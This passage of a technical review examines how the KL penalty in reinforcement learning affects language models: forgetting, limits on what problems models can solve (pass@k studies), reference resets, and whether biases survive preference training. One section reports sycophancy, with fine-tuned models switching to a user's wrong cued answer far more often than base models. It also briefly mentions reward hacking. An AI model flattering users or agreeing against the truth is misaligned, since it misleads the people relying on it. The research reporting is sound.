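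Song and colleagues compared the penalty with mixing some of the earlier kind of text into reinforcement learning. When that text made up 5% of the training tokens, mathematics accuracy was 23.9% and the held-out loss fell 0.147 below its starting value. None of the penalties did as well on both measures. The comparison gives mixing an advantage, because the model could learn new things from the added text, while a penalty can at best preserve what it had already learned. Mixing also gave lower accuracy on coding problems than reinforcement learning alone, at 15.9% against 20.3%. Still, for a developer who mainly wants to prevent forgetting and can use either method, mixing is the one to consider first.

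Other sweeps find the same trade-off at very different coefficients. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model learned to find paths between pairs of points, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. It forgot some of the earlier pairs when there was no penalty and struggled to learn new ones when the penalty was strong. A coefficient of 0.0001 gave the best balance. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) plots reward against retention for Llama-3.2-1B over a grid of coefficients. It also presents an algorithm that settles near the bend in the curve, so the developer does not have to choose among finished runs.

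Some direct evidence suggests that forgetting depends on distance itself. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much it forgets of older tasks. In a small test with handwritten digits, models trained by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence.

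A penalty does not always preserve earlier skills. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the ordinary penalty prevented 68% of the decline in mathematics seen without it, and kept 85% of the gain in chat. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it prevented only 26% of the decline. The 4-billion-parameter model forgot more mathematics with the penalty than without it, and also improved less at chat.

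### Why a small coefficient can still be expensive

The pass/fail formula assumes that the policy improves with the smallest possible move away from the base model, in which it stops giving wrong answers and changes nothing else. Because the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, training also changes the length, phrasing and layout of its answers, and all of these changes add to the penalty.

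If a correct answer receives a reward of 1, the penalty cancels that reward at a distance of 1/β nats. At β = 0.04 that is 25 nats. Raising the success rate from one in a million to 90% can take as little as half that distance, but a drift of 0.025 nats per token, far too small to notice, would add up to 25 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. At β = 0.001 the penalty doesn't cancel the reward until 1,000 nats, so it will seldom limit improvement. This fits the results of Song and colleagues, who found a serious loss of mathematics accuracy only at β = 0.1, where the penalty cancels the reward at 10 nats.

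*RL's Razor* gives some support to the idea that training moves a model further from the base model than necessary. The paper worked out which of the distributions that solve the digit task is closest to the base model. A model trained on examples from that distribution forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. GRPO has an additional problem because it scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. When all the responses are correct or all are wrong, the prompt gives no reward signal, but the penalty still pulls the policy back.

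These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments isolates them, and the planning results give reason not to use 1/β as a general rule. By that rule, a coefficient of 0.0001 should have been negligible, yet stronger penalties did hinder improvement. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, the length of the responses and how the code applies the penalty.

For learned reward models, the square-root ceiling matters most when the distance is a few nats. At 250 nats, where Stiennon and colleagues' model produced garbled summaries, the ceiling was above 22σ, far too high to have limited the gain.

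Watching the distance during training is more informative than reasoning from β. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* that the penalty may have little influence when the task needs only a small change. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on chat and on programming problems with a fixed penalty, the distance levelled off early, and so did the reward. They also tried a constraint that moves with the policy, in which the original model makes minimal corrections to each response and the policy learns from the corrected version. Both distance and reward then kept rising, so the fixed penalty had been limiting the reward. The extra reward was probably real improvement in programming, where it came from compiling and testing the code, but it is weaker evidence of better conversation in chat, where it came from a learned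 reward model.

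## Does the limit go away when the penalty is removed?

Many developers now train without the penalty, by setting β to zero. Models trained this way become much more accurate, but they rarely solve problems that the starting model could not already solve in a few hundred attempts. This suggests a second limit besides the penalty, which comes from the starting model and from how reinforcement learning collects its data. Researchers disagree about how firm this limit is.

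### Training needs successes to reinforce

GRPO gets no reward signal from problems where every response in the sampled group fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems where the model most needs a new line of reasoning.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes reinforcement learning needs. They trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. They varied how often the games showed a player switching tools at that point, then applied GRPO without a penalty.

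When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the small probability the model assigned to the hammer by a quarter to a half. The expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, computed from the model before training, predicted which runs would succeed. The chance of learning was 10% when about 10 such groups were expected, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before.

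Learning therefore takes many more responses when success is rare. With groups of 16, seeing 35 successful groups takes about 350,000 responses if one response in ten thousand succeeds, and about 35 million if one in a million does. These totals are only rough guides, because the figure of 35 comes from these puzzles and changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns from outcome rewards may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on its base model.

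A response that never appears in training can become likely if the same weights also produce a response that is rewarded elsewhere. In one run of the puzzles, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine tested obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. Success on other obstacles had taught it a general habit of switching tools.

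### Measuring what a model can solve at all

Average accuracy rises both when training makes a known solution more frequent and when it supplies a missing one. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A model that is right 1% of the time passes 92% of the time at k = 256. In practice, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include a correct one.

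If the starting model matches the trained model at large k, it could already produce solutions to about as many problems, and training mainly made those solutions more frequent. But the measure counts a lucky guess at a final answer as a success, and with an extremely large k, even random typing would solve every problem. It also doesn't show how useful the model is, because a person with 256 answers may not know which one is right.

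### Starting models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics comparisons used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

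In the most direct test of removing the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO and no penalty on 2,000 competition problems, then tested on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by 5 points. Five other algorithms, also without a penalty, ended between 67.0% and 69.7% at k = 256, so none of them noticeably increased that share. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. The tilted distribution would suggest the opposite, since it preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers. This is only one comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that the penalty was what limited the share of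 problems the model could solve.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it solved, which it got right in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer rested on sound reasoning.

A network of this size can also learn to solve more problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. From that reasoning it learned solutions that the base model seldom or never wrote.

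In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made the comparison question by question, counting how many each model solved at least once. They allowed thousands of attempts on most questions.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
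| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts can easily go unsolved when the test is repeated. But chance alone should not make losses outnumber gains for every model. The losses are small compared with the improvement in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, though the base and trained models both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts.

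Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the penalty. At 256 attempts per question, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher than the supervised model with one attempt (41% vs. 36%) but lower with 256 (55% vs. 67%).

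### How little has to change

For some models, choosing the first two tokens of the response gives most of the improvement that training does. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

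Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. The models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly afterwards. By the pass/fail formula, the two shifts could be made with a KL divergence of only about 0.7 and 1.2 nats, so a penalty with β = 0.04 would subtract less than 0.05 of a correct answer's reward for either change of opening. Small differences over thousands of later tokens could add to the divergence.

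The effect of the opening came from the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples that Olmo saw late in pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" in those examples and repeated that stage of training on a smaller scale. Making the resulting model open with "Chicken" gave 37% accuracy, compared with 2% without the replacement. The original model had already learned to reason after "Okay", but it did not use that word often enough.

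Cues explain gains on these benchmarks better than they explain the strongest trained models. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whose starting models had already learned to reason at length. Yang divided each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all of eight finished attempts. The third part, minus problems lost in the same way, was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four physics and mathematics problem sets. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change.

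Because eight attempts are few, Yang retested 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. When the starting model got more attempts and the trained model had to repeat its success, the difference remained on only five. Yang also took another set of problems, which the starting model solved only occasionally, and looked for the step that made the trained model's answer right. There was such a step in 26 cases, and in all of them it also appeared in the starting model's samples. In 17 of the 26, the starting model had written the step in wrong answers but had not carried it through.

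*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured the gain in image generators rather than language models. When a perfect judge chose the best image, about eight images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were as good as one from a version trained by reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. This number depended strongly on the prompt. When prompts specified position, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the starting model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

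Over 128 attempts, the trained image model solved 20 of the 398 prompts that the starting model missed, and missed 3 that the starting model solved. When given 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved half of those 20. Results from an image generator apply to language models only by analogy, but the pattern is similar. Training makes many rare successes common, and it also produces a few that the starting model does not easily reach with more sampling.

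### Cases where training built something new

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, have the best evidence for the other side. They pretrained a small transformer to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a string to a target symbol. Each attempt was limited to 256 tokens, and the harder problems needed too many single-rule steps to fit. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After training with GRPO, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

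The model did so by inventing shortcuts that combined several rules into one valid step, which it had not seen in pretraining. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each shortcut, and they saw the model discover more and reuse earlier ones. Supervised training on the model's own successful attempts improved faster at first, but then stalled and produced many invalid shortcuts. Copying a successful attempt also copies its mistakes, whereas GRPO compares the attempt with failed ones at the same problem.

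They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Supervised training first taught it to remove one gate at a time. This method could not finish circuits at four levels within the token limit. On those levels, the starting model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits in 16 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut that no training problem had required.

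These results are compatible with the idea that a model must sample successes to learn from them. In the symbol experiment, 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve by the ordinary method, so the model had successes to learn from, and the shortcuts it developed carried over to harder problems. The token limit was also part of the barrier. With a longer allowance, the starting model might have solved more of the problems step by step, and Yang's method would count much of the gain as finishing more answers. Even so, compressing several operations into a new, valid one is different from hesitating less. The penalty probably did not prevent this compression, since Abdulsalam and colleagues mention a KL term in the GRPO objective.

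Training on tasks with many steps also produces results that differ from those of Yue and colleagues. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. This held for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and two other models, and for three training algorithms. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent built on GLM 4.5 Air that did better in two attempts than its starting model in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the matter, because the starting models in Yue and colleagues' comparisons often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

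Long tasks blur the distinction between reliability and ability. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the task 12% of the time. The trained model does nothing new in any single step, but the starting model could not match it in any practical number of attempts. This change can require as little as about 7 nats of KL divergence from the starting model, so a penalty with a small coefficient would hardly discourage it.

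### Moving the reference model

The best-known argument that longer training helps comes from ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that reported solutions to problems the starting model had failed even when sampled extensively. ProRL kept the penalty. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the same series of models, the company started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason and trained it with β = 0.0001 for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions.

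As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. NVIDIA responded by periodically replacing the frozen reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which is called a reference reset. This returns the measured distance to zero, so the policy is no longer penalised for how far it has already moved. The company also restarted the optimiser's running averages at each reset. Compared with the starting model, accuracy rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

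The resets probably helped, and performance on code recovered from a sharp fall just after one of them. But NVIDIA also changed the data, the reward and the number of responses per prompt between stages, so the overall gain does not isolate the effect of resetting. The gain in accuracy is also weak evidence of new abilities. In Wu and colleagues' count, ProRL's second version lost more than three questions for each one it gained, though the first version kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. Four of the researchers behind that count had also worked on ProRL.

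Successive resets combine into one tilt with a smaller β, so a developer could instead keep the original reference and lower the coefficient to β/2 in the second stage and β/3 in the third. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this with a learned reward model. Lowering the coefficient worked better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked best. The paper suggests that a reset keeps the policy near the region reached in the previous stage, where the reward model was reliable, while a lower β lets the policy move in any direction.

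### Staying close without a penalty

A policy trained without a penalty does not necessarily move far from its base model. Dymetman notes that a right-or-wrong reward has no single best policy, because every policy that always answers correctly gets the same reward. Adding the penalty would favor the one closest to the base model. *RL's Razor* argues that reinforcement learning tends towards nearby policies even without the penalty, because it learns from the model's own responses and so mostly adjusts the probability of text the model was already fairly likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can pull a model towards text it would almost never have produced.

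The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. Without any penalty, reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left older ones almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores but caused more forgetting. A simpler algorithm that learned only from successes also stayed close to the base model, so the cause seems to be learning from the model's own samples, whether or not it also learns from failures. Distance from the base model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, compared with 96% in the paper's small test with digits.

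This tendency to find solutions close to the base model does little good when the reward favours something far from it. The models that Li, Cao and colleagues trained without a penalty lost 14 to 18 points on factual questions, and Ziegler and colleagues' policy ended up producing gibberish.

### What the penalty is responsible for

The penalty can make a model less reliable on problems it is able to solve. Strong coefficients reduced accuracy in the sweeps described earlier, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found the same, with no loss at β = 0.001 but a drop of more than five points at β = 0.1. A fixed reference can also slow learning in a long run, as NVIDIA found. But the penalty explains little of the limit on which problems a model can solve at all, because that limit remained when Yue and colleagues trained without the penalty.

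The starting model matters much more. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised a base model's score on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics from 21.7% to 24.9%. When reinforcement learning started after supervised fine-tuning, the score rose from 46.7% to 48.5%. The two starting scores were 25 percentage points apart, several times the gain from either run, though more reinforcement learning might have narrowed the difference.

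How much reinforcement learning can add also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a base model that had not finished pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas after supervised fine-tuning it only made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that there may be no single answer to whether reinforcement learning creates abilities, because the answer depends on what the model could do beforehand.

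Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. No leading developer appears to have published a large-k comparison of its biggest model before and after reinforcement learning. There are three reasons to expect a looser limit in those models. A run with a hundred times as many samples can find successes that are a hundred times rarer, a stronger starting model has more skills to combine, and long tasks turn small gains in reliability into large ones. All three would apply with β at zero. A policy that learns more has to move further from the reference model, so the penalty could matter more in such a run, but only if the developer kept β substantial and never updated the reference.

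## Which flaws of the starting model survive?

The critics' objection that the penalty preserves the starting model's faults holds only for faults that earn less reward than good behaviour. A fault that doesn't affect the reward tends to survive at any β, and most of the biases that researchers have tracked through preference training seem to be of this kind.

### The reward gap matters more than the penalty

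Suppose the reference model gives a flawed response to some prompt 10% of the time and a good response otherwise. In the tilted distribution, the odds of the flawed response are its reference odds multiplied by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the good response's reward minus the flawed response's reward. The table shows how often the flawed response still occurs at the optimum.

| How the reward treats the flaw | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
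|---|---|---|
| Penalises it by 1 | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| Penalises it by 0.1 | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Makes no difference | 10% | 10% |
| Favours it by 0.1 | 10.9% | 23% |
| Favours it by 0.5 | 15.5% | 94% |

The critics are right that staying close to the base model partly preserves flaws that the reward penalises, but a developer can remove more of such a flaw by lowering β or by penalising the flaw more heavily in the reward.

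If a flawed response and a sound one earn the same reward, lowering β doesn't help. Setting β to zero doesn't reliably remove the flaw either, because training may then settle on just one of the two, which could be the flawed one. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that training settled on one response in small transformers.

The penalty is useful when the reward slightly favours a flaw. For example, human judges may give flattering answers somewhat higher marks. A strong penalty then keeps flattery near its original rate, when it would come to dominate the model's answers under a weak one.

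Some flaws don't show in any single response. There is nothing wrong with a story about a male engineer, so it doesn't warrant a lower reward. The bias only appears across many stories, when nearly all the engineers are men, and a reward that scores each story separately leaves that proportion unchanged.

### When people disagree

The penalty can also distort opinions that the reward model has learned perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work this out for prompts such as a request to suggest a drink, where people reasonably want different things. The difference between two rewards stands for the log odds of people's preference, and at β = 1 the exponential in the tilted distribution turns it back into plain odds:

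odds in the tuned model = odds in the reference model × odds among people

If 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, the odds among people are 1.5. If the reference model suggests coffee 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. The tuned model's odds are the product, 0.375, so it suggests coffee about 27% of the time, although most people prefer coffee. If the reference model suggests coffee 1% of the time, the tuned model suggests it 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where one side's preference practically disappears, preference collapse.

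A smaller β doesn't solve the problem. The formula raises the human odds to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 the tuned model suggests coffee 94% of the time and the tea drinkers lose out instead. A β of about 0.23 gives 60% for this pair of answers, but a pair with different reference odds would need a different value. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family (the f-divergences) doesn't help either, because the reference odds stay in the formula.

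Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty whose optimum reproduces people's preferences exactly. They wrote it as an unknown function of the policy's probability for a response, which led to a differential equation. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is to add −ln π to the reward, which is the entropy bonus with its coefficient fixed at 1. The objective no longer includes the reference model, and if 60% of people prefer a response, the model gives it 60% of the time.

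In practice, the bonus alone fails much as it did for Ziegler and colleagues, because almost all strings of tokens are meaningless. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B with only the bonus, its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty.

The working version brings back the reference model as a filter. It applies only the entropy bonus where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty where it is below. The tested thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.5, make sense only for single tokens, since no long response is that probable as a whole. The method therefore treats all tokens above the threshold as if they were equally probable under the reference model, and still discourages the rest.

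To test the match, they sampled pairs of responses and measured the divergence between the model's relative preference for the two and the reward model's. At β = 1, the divergence for Llama-2-7B fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from zero. The average response also grew from 108 tokens to 254, and entropy fell even though the new term rewards higher entropy. A response's probability shrinks with every added token, so differences in length can easily outweigh differences in opinion in this measure. The algebra is convincing, but the experiment is weak evidence that the method makes a model's opinions more representative.

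Matching the split in people's preferences is also the wrong goal for many prompts. If 60% of labellers choose the correct answer to a factual question, a model that matches them will be wrong 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore limit this goal to questions without a single right answer.

### Did the anchor preserve these biases?

When a bias survives preference training, the constraint keeping the model close to its base is one possible cause. Another is that the training provided little signal against the bias. One way to tell which is responsible is to compare methods that use a reference model with methods that don't.

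In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for prejudice against speakers of African American English. They showed Llama 3 8B tweets in that dialect and in Standard American English, asked it to complete a sentence about the writer, and compared how probable words such as "lazy" and "brilliant" were after each dialect. A word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and a positive score means the word is more probable after African American English.

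They then trained the model with three methods on Anthropic's comparisons of responses by helpfulness or harmlessness. RLOO is a simpler alternative to PPO and has the usual KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, but its formula still contains the reference model and β. ORPO has no reference model.

| Model | Reference model in training | Average score for unfavourable traits |
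|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | | 0.35 |
| After RLOO | Yes | 0.43 |
| After DPO | Yes | 0.55 |
| After ORPO | No | 0.61 |

The association with unfavourable traits grew under all three methods, and most under the one without an anchor, so the anchor can't explain why the bias survived. More likely, nothing in the training countered it, since the comparisons were not about dialect and the training was light. Barnhart and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the average reward on 1,000 test responses rose from 0.062 to at most 0.071. In Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned much more extensively, the score for this association was lower, at 0.15, though that model associated most traits of any kind with Standard American English.

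Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate about 75,000 of the training examples into African American English, but training on the translations didn't remove the pattern either. This makes sense, because training on more text in a dialect doesn't reward a model for judging its speakers differently.

They also report that supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the biases harder to change. The anchor could have caused this, since the fine-tuned model was then the reference, but the two runs also differed in optimiser and batch size.

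Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closest to separating the anchor from the training signal. They put 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout training, and had GPT-4o classify each response as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning did the most to set the models' positions, and did so early. On immigration, fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral responses by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training.

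Preference training on two popular datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, but it was substantial for some topics. Support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, which has no reference model, though by only 1 under DPO. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses mostly took the same position and differed in tone, length or style. Training on these pairs therefore gave the model little information about which position to take.

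The researchers then trained models on a stronger preference signal. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it, and the models were trained to prefer one side. PPO still hardly moved the 3-billion-parameter Llama on immigration. Support changed by 0 points when training favoured support, and by −2 when it favoured opposition. Lowering β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, allowed more drift. This is the best evidence that the penalty itself can preserve a model's values, because the training data clearly favoured changing them.

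Even so, other things besides the anchor can keep a model close to its starting point. When training favoured support, SimPO, which has no reference model, raised it by only 15 points, compared with 53 under DPO, which has one. SimPO's updates shrink once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin, so it can stop changing the model early even without an anchor. Bhatia and colleagues also found that a larger β moved values further under DPO, the opposite of what the exact optimum implies. A bias that survives DPO is therefore poor evidence about what a KL penalty would do in reinforcement learning.

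### Biases that begin in pretraining

Because OLMo 7B's pretraining data is public, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) could trace gender bias from the text to the finished model. In a sample of the data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the models write about each occupation and measured how far the gender split was from even, on a scale from 0 (even) to 0.5 (all one gender). The base model scored 0.35, which is equivalent to an average occupation being 85% one gender.

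Supervised fine-tuning reduced the score to 0.21, and DPO then raised it to 0.25. The final model over-represented women in most occupations, which means the old bias had not simply returned. But it still put fewer women in traditionally male jobs than in others, so part of the stereotype survived a large change in the overall balance.

The anchor in DPO evidently didn't keep the proportions fixed. The preference data may have shifted them by accident, since the preferred answers leaned less towards men than the rejected ones did. The comparison with the base model is less secure, because Thaler and colleagues gave that model unfinished sentences to continue but asked the tuned models questions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the prompts.

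Biases can also carry over when no stage of training anchors the model to its base. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the supervised fine-tuning data of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, including the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment described as having 90% survival to one described as having 10% mortality. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The groups overlapped a good deal, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

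The biases were often barely visible before fine-tuning. One test measures whether a conclusion's plausibility affects how a model judges an argument's logic. T5's score on it went from −0.03 to 0.50 after fine-tuning on its original data, and OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, the direction of the bias still depended on the pretrained model in most cases. Pretraining seems to have created a tendency that fine-tuning made visible. A penalty for moving away from the base model would have worked against the changes in both T5 and OLMo.

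Pretraining can also affect the final model through the reward model, which usually starts as a pretrained language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models based on Llama and on Gemma, and traced them to the pretrained models. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. A developer who drops the KL penalty may therefore still train towards a pretrained model's values. If the reward model and the policy come from the same family, the reward may even favour the policy's existing bias, and weakening the KL penalty would then make that bias worse.

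### A flaw that fine-tuning adds

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, seems to come largely from fine-tuning. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue was a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact, badly labelled examples or a fake earlier answer from the model. An answer counts as flipped if the model was right without the cue and chose the cued answer with it.

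| Model family | Flipped answers, base model | Flipped answers, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer answers to flip, so the counts somewhat overstate the contrast. Gupta and colleagues also give rates for OLMo-2 at successive training stages. Among questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, the base model flipped on 5.3% and the supervised fine-tuned model on 57.7%. The internal pattern that separated flipped answers from the rest changed little during the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed supervised fine-tuning.

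OLMo-2 is a single case, and all the models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. Base models may also resist misleading cues partly because they make less use of the prompt in general. Qwen's base model, however, flipped more often than its fine-tuned version. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because its pretraining data included text written by earlier fine-tuned models. If so, a base model can now pick up the habits of fine-tuned models during pretraining.

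Keeping a model close to its supervised fine-tuned version can therefore preserve a fault that did not come from pretraining. As a rough guide, if the reference model gives the cued answer to a single prompt 57.7% of the time, lowering that rate to 5.3% requires the reward for resisting the cue to exceed the reward for following it by about 3.2β. At β = 0.1 the required gap is 0.32, which is easy to reach with a verifiable reward that gives 1 for a correct answer. It is harder to reach with human judges, who may like being agreed with. If they favour agreement by 0.1, the rate of cued answers rises to 79% at the same β.

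Using the base model as the reference would preserve OLMo-2's original resistance to cues, but it would also penalise the policy for everything useful it learned in supervised fine-tuning, such as how to answer a question. In Qwen's case, the same choice would preserve unwanted behaviour.

### Improving the reference model

One reply to the critics is to keep the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, but fix the reference model first. The formula supports this well, because cutting a flaw from 10% to 1% of the reference model's responses cuts its odds in the fine-tuned model by a factor of 11 at any β. This holds even if the flaw doesn't affect the reward or the reward slightly favours it. With a reward gap of 0.1 in the flaw's favour and β = 0.1, the final rate is 2.7% instead of 23%.

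Korbak tested an early version of this remedy, in which human preferences shape the model from the start of pretraining. A scoring function rates the training text, and the model learns to predict text given its score. Developers can then ask the model for high-scoring text. The model still learns from bad text, but as an example of low-scoring text. Of several ways to use preferences in pretraining, this simple method gave the best alignment and was the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke bad output. Using feedback from the start also tended to work better than adding it only in fine-tuning.

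That is encouraging, but someone has to know about the flaw in advance and have a way to score it. Offensive language is a fairly easy target. A prejudice that appears only when a model compares two dialects is much harder, because each document may be unobjectionable on its own. The scoring function is also a proxy, and it can be wrong just as a reward model can.

The other obvious approach is to filter or rebalance the pretraining data. Thaler et al. and Itzhak et al. both recommend working on pretraining, but neither group trained a model on corrected data to test whether the bias disappeared. Filtering may also not be enough, because a model can exaggerate whatever imbalance remains. Thaler et al. found an average gender imbalance of 0.25 in the pretraining text they sampled and 0.35 in the base model.

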